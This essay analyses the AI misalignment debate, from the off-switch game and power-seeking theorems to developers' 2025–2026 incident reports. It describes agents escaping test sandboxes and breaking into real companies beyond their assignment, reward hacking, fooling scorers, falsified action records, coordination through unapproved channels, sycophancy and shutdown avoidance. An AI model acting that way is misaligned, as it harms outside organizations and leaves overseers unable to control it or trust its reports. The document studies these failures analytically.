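The designers can penalize locked doors too, but only if they think of it. Richard Mallah, another participant in the thread, said there were too many such caveats to add, and that companies would have commercial reasons to release a system before it was safe enough. Russell saw no hope of working out the right values in advance and putting them into the machine.

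As a more general safeguard, the designers could penalize anything that makes shutdown less likely, but people seldom switch off a robot that is working well, so this would discourage good work. They could instead give the robot the full reward of 1 for being switched off. It would then leave its switch alone, but if it might spill the coffee, its best plan would be to get itself switched off immediately. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that earlier researchers met a similar difficulty and could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

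Late in the thread, LeCun listed some points on which he thought he and Russell might agree. The first was that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, which is very nearly the specification premise. He concluded that people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought he and Russell perhaps disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. LeCun was therefore mainly denying the correction premise.

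Both men cited Facebook as evidence. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell took this as proof that capable people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun saw an ordinary case of people noticing bad effects and fixing them. The example supports Russell's point that people can specify the wrong objective and LeCun's point that they can correct it, but it is weak evidence about advanced AI because Facebook's software could not resist the change.

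LeCun expected machines to be easier to correct than people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, while laws and education can only influence people. But the coffee robot, like Omohundro's chess robot, has the same reason to prevent a change to its goal as to prevent shutdown. LeCun also considered instrumental subgoals much weaker than hardwired drives, again citing animals such as orangutans. That may be true of animals, but a machine that simply maximizes a score measures a lost cup of coffee and a penalty on the same scale, so its subgoals are not inherently weaker.

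Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, moderated the discussion. LeCun had suggested using AI systems to set the objectives of other, equally powerful AI systems. He compared the systems that set objectives to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces images and another, the discriminator, judges them. Bengio replied that learned judges tend to be biased. If developers train the image-producing network against a judge that never changes, it learns to produce a single kind of output that the judge accepts. An AI system that sets objectives could have similar biases.

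Bengio thought people would probably learn to handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. If so, part of the dispute was about how much risk is acceptable, which more knowledge of AI would not settle. In his last message, Bengio gave the best answer to LeCun's plan to correct objectives as problems appear. He argued that as systems become more powerful, they can exploit a flawed objective more easily, each mistake does more damage, and people have less time to react.

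Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, took a position between the two. She agreed that aligning a machine's values was difficult and still a research problem, but asked why anyone would build a coffee robot without first giving it priorities that rule out killing. She expected that combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning would bring a solution closer.

LeCun also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous system, the participants in the debate were "arguing about the sex of angels". This complaint was reasonable in 2019, but it is weaker now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out long programming tasks with little supervision.

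### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell proposed that people stop giving machines fixed objectives. He and his colleagues at Berkeley had already studied this idea in the off-switch game, played between a robot and a human. The robot can carry out a plan without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it does not know exactly how much the plan is worth to her.

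For example, suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the human wants coffee, in which case the plan is worth 1, and a 20% chance that coffee would make her ill, in which case it is worth −2. These numbers are invented too. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the robot waits, a human who knows her own interests will allow the plan when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. Waiting is worth 0.8, twice as much as acting without asking.

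In Russell's coffee example, a 20% chance of shutdown was a 20% chance of failure. In this game, the chance of shutdown is also 20%, but the human shuts the robot down only when its plan would do harm, so the robot gains by allowing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

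The result is less reassuring when the human makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8 − 1.2e, which is better than acting alone only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, acting alone is worth 0.97 and waiting is worth 0.99 − 1.01e, so waiting is better only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time.

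Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the plan's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets a plan of value U go ahead, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices closely follow the plan's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. Their example of a case where the robot should not defer is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, since it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

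*The Off-Switch Game* thus supports Russell's claim about fixed objectives, but it also shows an important exception to instrumental convergence, since a robot that is unsure of its goal and trusts human judgment can have a reason to keep its off switch working. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The numerical example shows that uncertainty may not be enough in that case.

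Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They assumed that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it could learn her preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself. Designers must also still specify the robot's initial beliefs. If those beliefs rule out the possibility that coffee could make someone ill, the robot will have no reason to ask.

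### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2019, Russell called his coffee example a simple mathematical observation, but the example involved only one robot with one goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to find out how general the observation was. They cite Zador and LeCun's article among the works that attribute such worries to seeing human traits in machines, and argue that the tendency to seek power comes instead from the structure of the agent's environment.

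They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and follows an optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would earn more. They prove that, in certain environments, "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and that a very patient agent will usually avoid being shut down.

"Most" here refers to a count of the ways rewards could be assigned to outcomes. Suppose an agent can go to one of three places and must stay there forever: shutdown, room A or room B. The rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these places in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four it is optimal to avoid shutdown. The theorems extend this count to any set of rewards and guarantee that at least half of the rearrangements favour the option with more possibilities. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions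 make it optimal to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues measure power by average achievable reward, but their result is not true by definition, because gaining power is not always the best way to earn reward. They construct a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. When rewards are random, the action that leads to more power is the better choice only a third of the time.

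The theorems also rest on narrow assumptions, covering only agents that see the whole state of their environment and behave optimally, which trained systems rarely do. Turner and colleagues warn that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. They add that designers normally try to choose a good reward function, whereas the theorems count every rearrangement equally.

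Later work relaxed the assumption of optimal behaviour, and Turner came to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) considers decision procedures ranging from optimal to random. It finds that a tendency to seek power requires only that the procedure be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its settings can direct it towards different outcomes. For a toy environment, an appendix to the paper raises the guaranteed share of rearrangements that favour avoiding shutdown from one half to three-quarters.

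In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023) add the training process to the model. They assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training, which allows for goal misgeneralization. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent offered a new choice between shutdown and continued operation will probably avoid shutdown. An engineer could still object that a trained network may not have the kind of single, stable goal they assume.

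The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that such results support fears of catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes between power being useful for an agent's goals, the agent pursuing power, and the agent pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. On this view, an agent's other values can limit its pursuit of power, much as safeguard terms would in LeCun's proposal.

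Thorstad also criticizes the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, his name for a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If shutdown in the three-place example became five such states, Dreamland would contain five of the seven places, and the highest reward would fall there in five-sevenths of the arrangements. "Most" reward functions would now favour what is effectively shutdown. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but Thorstad argues that in that case the method of counting states never showed much about shutdown.

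Thorstad's objection about training is more important for practitioners. An agent acts on the values it has, so the number of rearrangements of those values that would favour bad behaviour matters only if training could easily have produced them. He thinks a superintelligent system trained on reasonably good data would be unlikely to acquire such values by accident. To show that models have moral understanding, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. But the test shows only how the model answers, not how it would act, and the misalignment argument is compatible with a system that may understand human values without sharing them.

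Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence. He uses a more general model than Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can rank final outcomes in any way, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But this often doesn't help to predict what an agent will do, because many of its options can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals. Predictions are more reliable for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, so on this analysis instrumental convergence is of little use for predicting what an ordinary coffee robot will do and more useful for the extreme systems that worried Bostrom.

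The theorems weaken Zador and LeCun's original claim that a survival drive would have to be built in, because avoiding shutdown is usually the best policy for an idealized agent with a randomly chosen goal, even if nobody programmed it to survive. They do much less to weaken LeCun's later position in the Facebook thread, because he expected designers to choose goals carefully and correct their mistakes. Researchers have since observed some language models interfering with shutdown procedures in tests, though it is unclear whether this comes from reasoning about a task, habits learned in training, or imitating human writing.

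### LeCun, Bengio and Hinton

LeCun's position has changed little. In the 2019 thread he said that autonomous systems would need an objective with a trainable part, so that people could teach them to behave. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a machine that predicts the results of its actions and chooses those that best meet its objective. The designers fix part of the objective, and the machine learns the rest. He has since called this approach objective-driven AI and included guardrails among the objectives. He does not think that language models will reach human-level intelligence, because in his view they lack an adequate model of the world and cannot really plan.

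LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people but denies that today's leading method will achieve this. His preferred design resembles Russell's coffee robot more than a language model does, because it explicitly searches for actions that best satisfy an objective. Its safety would depend heavily on whether its guardrails cover the important cases and whether people can still change them later.

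Bengio now recommends nearly the opposite design. According to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a personal blog post, he said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could give them dangerous drives. The post presents this as one side of a debate with LeCun. If Bengio's design works, it would avoid the coffee problem, since a system with no goal has no reason to resist being switched off. But people want AI that acts for them, and a developer could turn a good predictor into an agent by asking it which action would work best and then carrying out that action.

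Bengio has become more concerned since 2019, but his messages in the Facebook thread show that he had already accepted much of the argument. He wrote that future systems might defeat attempts to give them safe objectives, although "probably not in the near future". He has mainly changed his mind about the capability premise, particularly its timing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he concluded that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within years. He has also said that wanting to feel good about his own work had made it easier to dismiss the danger.

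Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio for work on neural networks, gave similar reasons. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or longer to become smarter than people, but no longer did. One reason was that many copies of a digital model can learn from different data and share what they learn, which human brains can't do. He also argued that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that gaining control helps with almost any task. Hinton thus accepts instrumental convergence, which LeCun regards as a weak influence on behaviour.

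Unfamiliarity can't explain why LeCun, Bengio and Hinton disagree. All three know neural networks as well as anyone, and LeCun and Bengio had discussed the argument with Russell. When Bengio and Hinton explained why they changed their minds, both pointed to how quickly AI systems had improved, and neither mainly credited a new argument. LeCun saw the same improvements but didn't draw the same conclusion.

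### Control as an engineering matter

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for confidence. LeCun relies mostly on well-designed objectives, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit what a system can do even if its objective is wrong. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A very capable system may have little power if its owners give it few permissions, monitor it, audit its work and install fail-safes. In the coffee example, this would mean building a robot that can't reach its own switch or lock the door.

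They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. Companies would not put an untested system in charge of anything important, they argue, and a machine that took instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs first. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to learn from those failures. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem for researchers to work on.

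Narayanan and Kapoor mainly deny the correction premise. They also doubt the capability premise when it means a superintelligence that people could not control. They can accept the specification premise, since the safeguards they recommend are useful because objectives may be wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about minor jobs is weaker if a system can distinguish low-stakes tests from important work, because it could behave well until it has more power. Their argument also depends on companies withholding power, but customers are already giving coding agents broad access to their computers. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 got past a barrier that engineers had built to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that engineers should build better barriers, just as they should build better bridges after a collapse. That answer is convincing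 as long as such failures remain small enough for engineers to study and repair.

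## What developers call it when their own systems misbehave

A developer writes an incident report after its own system has misbehaved, and has to name the failure, give a cause and choose a remedy, whereas surveys and interviews record answers to someone else's questions. Developers have legal and commercial reasons to prefer some names to others. They may prefer "misconfiguration", which suggests that somebody chose a wrong setting, to "misalignment", which suggests that the product itself is at fault. The remedy is often better evidence of what a developer thinks went wrong than the name is, because a remedy takes time and money.

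### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot praise almost anything users told it. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "rolled back" the update, a term software firms use for undoing a faulty release.

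OpenAI wrote that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it did not identify an error in its code. It trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers. Users give a flattering answer a thumbs-up immediately, before it does any harm, so training on those ratings favours flattery. This is specification gaming, although OpenAI wrote only that desirable qualities such as supportiveness can have "unintended side effects".

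Others described the same behaviour differently. Willison (2025), a software engineer who blogs about AI, called it a "bug in ChatGPT's personality" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in a newsletter for AI practitioners, attributed it to "lapses in quality control during the alignment process". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* came closest to the language of goals, defining sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. These descriptions are compatible, since "bug" can mean that a product does something its makers did not want.

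The rollback is poor evidence of how OpenAI classified the failure, because restoring an earlier model would fix either a coding error or an unwanted goal without any diagnosis. OpenAI's other remedies are more informative. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to steer the model away from flattery in training and in its system prompt, and to have more people test updates before release. The first of these repairs the objective, though perhaps not completely, because people can stay satisfied for years with a friend who never contradicts them. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded in a fuller postmortem that it should test for problems of behaviour and personality as it would for any safety risk.

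The case of GPT-4o's flattery mostly supports practitioners who expect developers to fix such failures as they appear. Users complained, and by 30 April they had the earlier model back. GPT-4o resembled the chatbot that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagined in 2020, which made people happy and careless, but its flattery was crude enough for users to notice.

Anthropic made a similar repair before releasing Mythos Preview. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed training from an earlier copy and changed the tasks to keep these habits from returning. Engineers would recognize this procedure from fixing software bugs, although here the model had learned the fault.

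### The break-ins of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, models from four companies broke into the computers of real organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability, in addition to attacking the practice targets the testers had given them.

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and a second, more critical post on 31 August. A Meta spokesperson gave a statement on 5 August, which Willison quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Google confirmed its case on 18 September, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026).

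| Account | Label | Cause named | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" | A misconfigured test environment | More monitoring, stricter checks on partners, some further training |
| Meta, 5 August | None for the model's behaviour | "A misconfiguration by Irregular", a testing company | An investigation and a promised "full retrospective" |
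| OpenAI, 26 August | "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario"; "reward hacking" | Impossible tasks, persistent models, messages between agents | Isolation, monitoring, alignment training, a new incident procedure |
| Anthropic, 31 August | "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues" | The misconfiguration and, in part, flawed training environments | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, repaired training environments |
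| Google, 18 September | "the model acted appropriately" | A bug in the test environment | Changes to the testing partner's procedures |

### OpenAI's first repair

OpenAI's staff first handled the problem much as a competent security team would handle any serious bug. On 27 June, an alarm alerted them to unusual activity by agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of a piece of shared internal software. The staff took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July.

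On 8 July, agents got out by a different route, and by 11 July they were breaking into Hugging Face. The repair had closed one way out without changing whatever made the agents look for one. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

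By August, OpenAI was looking for the cause in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without access to the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made such behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

Most of this is reward hacking, but one part looks more like goal misgeneralization. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they generalized this behavior to improvised channels nobody had approved. The original reward for cooperation seems to have been sound, although later training also reinforced cooperation through the improvised channels.

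OpenAI's phrase "outlier scenario" is only partly justified. The circumstances may have been rare. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so the incident might not have happened if every task had been solvable. But OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for unapproved tools during training.

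The company writes that it has "patched" the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It also found that the instructions and controls around its commercial products can make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. This will encourage engineers, because it suggests that much of the behaviour depends on how people set the model up. But about 700 agents took part in the attack, so a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven.

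OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack, and locked its weights away. If it had blamed only the test environment, it could have moved the same model to a better one. Its plans include tighter isolation and monitoring, which would also help against human intruders, and changes to how it trains models, which would not. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly" into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and it is adding a procedure for misalignment to its incident plan.

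### The independent investigation

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. They work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, so they are not practitioners in the sense used here. They call such events "misalignment incidents" without OpenAI's qualification about outliers.

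OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An agent that can fool the scorer can pass every task, not just one whose answer it has stolen. The agents joined the attack even though their written reasoning showed that they recognized it was outside their assignment. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least one agent described the activity as malicious and stayed out of it.

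Agents with many different tasks settled on the same intermediate aim, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. This is a weak example because all the tasks came from one test and the agents were exchanging ideas. The account contains no evidence that agents tried to survive or to prevent changes to their goals. They did try to falsify records of their actions, because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI found little evidence that they were also trying to deceive human reviewers.

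The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also relied on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read most of the transcripts. They admit that they chose some of their wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

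They did not examine OpenAI's remedies. According to The Decoder, METR has since proposed that investigators find out whether training reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause. The answers would help show whether a developer had fixed the model or only the environment it ran in.

### One faulty test environment and three verdicts

The break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models all happened in tests that Irregular ran. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular told reporters Google's case involved the "same issue" as the others. Internet access was open when it should have been closed. Because the three companies were dealing with much the same fault, their descriptions of it can be compared fairly directly.

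In its statement, Meta blamed the misconfiguration and added that its model had "exploited a security vulnerability" much as other companies' models had. The statement included no assessment of that behaviour. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called it "very brief and vague". Irregular said the Meta case was neither an escape nor a sophisticated attack, according to Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system*.

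Google went further and approved of what its model had done. It said the model had stopped in all three cases once it recognized that it was in a real company's systems, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite people to look. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that Google told the affected organizations and worked with its partner on changes to the tests. Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, also said the events showed the importance of training models to act responsibly. Her statement implies that protection depends partly on the model, even though Google blamed the environment.

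Anthropic was more critical than Google, which had called similar behaviour appropriate. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems, belonging to three organizations in all. In one, an experimental model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic welcomed this but wrote that "even that model went further before stopping than we would want".

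The open connection explains how Anthropic's models could reach real companies, but not what they did when they found evidence that the companies were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. But the environment was at fault in all three, so it can't by itself explain why one model stopped and another carried on.

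Anthropic's mistake makes the models' behaviour easier to excuse. The company had told the models they had no internet access, and one invented target shared its name with a real website. A human tester with the same instructions might also have attacked the wrong company, at least at first. "Operational failure" is a reasonable label for that part of the incident.

### "A goal of its own"

Anthropic wrote in July that it had seen no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". The models had carried out the task they were given in the test, mostly with a false belief about where they were. Hugging Face's staff made a similar point about the OpenAI agent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

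Both statements may be true, but neither is evidence against the misalignment argument. Omohundro's chess robot has no goal of its own either, only the one its makers gave it. A model that harms a stranger while pursuing an assigned target is similar. Its makers wanted it to find the target within the exercise, but it pursued the target outside it. An engineer who defines misalignment as a machine having its own goals will rarely find it in an incident report, but several incidents in these reports may qualify under Russell's definition.

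In its second post, Anthropic came much closer to Russell's view. It named the alignment issues as "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which almost describes the coffee robot. The events of April to July were the same, but Anthropic had investigated further, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions during its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain those actions. According to Eastern Eye, agents took unauthorized actions in ten of 122 tests across seven models. There were 19 separate incidents, nearly all involving Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

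Anthropic also tested its theory about the cause by training a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then placing it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack simulated companies. It would also tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding cheating in training can produce the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what happened in July, because Anthropic chose the flawed environments deliberately and the result makes the company's quality control look good. Anthropic writes that cheating in training is not the only cause.

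The same post describes an ordinary software fault that could have affected alignment. In some training runs, misconfigured code accidentally rewarded or penalized a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is doing. As with the reversed sign in the GPT-2 experiment, fixing the code would not undo what a model had already learned.

Anthropic's first label still appeared in at least one source after the company revised it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, is dated the day after the second post but still attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments.

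### How classification changes a measurement

In June 2026, METR published time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on how METR counts those runs. It is 11.3 hours if they count as failures, about 71 hours if METR discards them, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

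An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different results. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves 40 honestly, fails 20 and cheats on the other 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 67% if the cheating runs are discarded, since 40 of the remaining 60 succeeded. The model's time horizon is below 20 hours by the first method and above 20 hours by the other two.

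Each scoring method reflects a view of what went wrong. Counting a cheat as a success accepts the written test as the whole specification, while counting it as a failure judges the model by what the testers meant. Discarding the run treats the test as faulty and leaves open what the model could have done honestly. The figure of 11.3 hours is probably the most useful one for a company deciding whether the model can do a programmer's job. Someone worried about misalignment can't dismiss the cheating runs as easily, because cheating on a difficult task also takes skill.

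### Engineers' reactions

Engineers who commented in public mostly treated the incidents as security failures. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was "taken aback" by how long the companies had taken to notice and surprised that they had not been monitoring their agents in real time. That criticism fits the view in *AI as Normal Technology* that permissions and monitoring should limit what a system can do.

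Willison files the incidents on his blog under "accidental cyberattacks". When Google's case became public, he joked that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench", as though breaking the law were another benchmark. The newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* also calls the attack accidental. The word fits the developers, who did not intend an attack, better than it fits the agents, which knew that the attack was outside their task.

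Willison (2026) also quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who asked whether isolating agents is enough. Green warned that personal agents that can reach one another through email and shared documents have what a computer worm needs. His concern that bad behaviour could spread between agents doesn't depend on any view of their goals.

A sceptic could say that the models hacked because the companies had told them to. Huo said on the radio that Meta had told its models to hack. The objection is a fair reply to headlines about machines turning on their makers, and it is stronger for Meta and Google, whose models apparently mistook real companies for practice targets. It is much weaker for OpenAI, whose agents were told to exploit a particular piece of software but attacked another company to learn how the test was scored.

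These few people were quoted by journalists or already write about AI, so their comments don't show what engineers in general think. But the comments suggest why the incidents may have changed fewer minds about misalignment than one might expect, since someone can be alarmed by every break-in and conclude only that companies need better security.

### Reasons to distrust the labels

The companies were also writing for customers, regulators and possibly courts. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Record expected the case to raise questions of liability.

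Google had known since late July about its model's break-ins but told the public only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. It said they had not warranted disclosure because the model did no damage. Meta launched a coding agent the same week it made its statement. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in the leading models and that security was becoming more important to customers choosing a supplier. A company selling to those customers has good reason to blame a contractor's settings before its own model.

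The milder label does not always serve a company's commercial interest. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown of AI development, and evidence of misalignment strengthens the case for one. Yet its first post listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of them favourable to Anthropic. The labels are therefore best read as what each company was prepared to say in public, and the engineers who investigated may have used other words among themselves.

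### The staff letter

Staff at AI companies also signed an open letter in their own names, which takes more commitment than answering an anonymous survey. The letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), is about the pace of automated AI development and had more than 1,100 signatories at launch. Anthropic writes that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed, and describes the letter as a call for greater coordination on pacing.

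The letter is still weak evidence that practitioners accept the misalignment argument, because people could sign it for other reasons. A security engineer might want time to build better defences, and someone else might fear misuse, mass unemployment or a race between governments. Someone who rejects instrumental convergence could still think that companies should not automate their research faster than they can check the results. Signatories may also include safety staff, who accepted the argument long before July. We can't use the number of signatures to estimate the share of practitioners who support the letter without knowing how many saw it and declined to sign. Anyone who signed at launch did so before OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's second post and the disclosures by Meta and Google.
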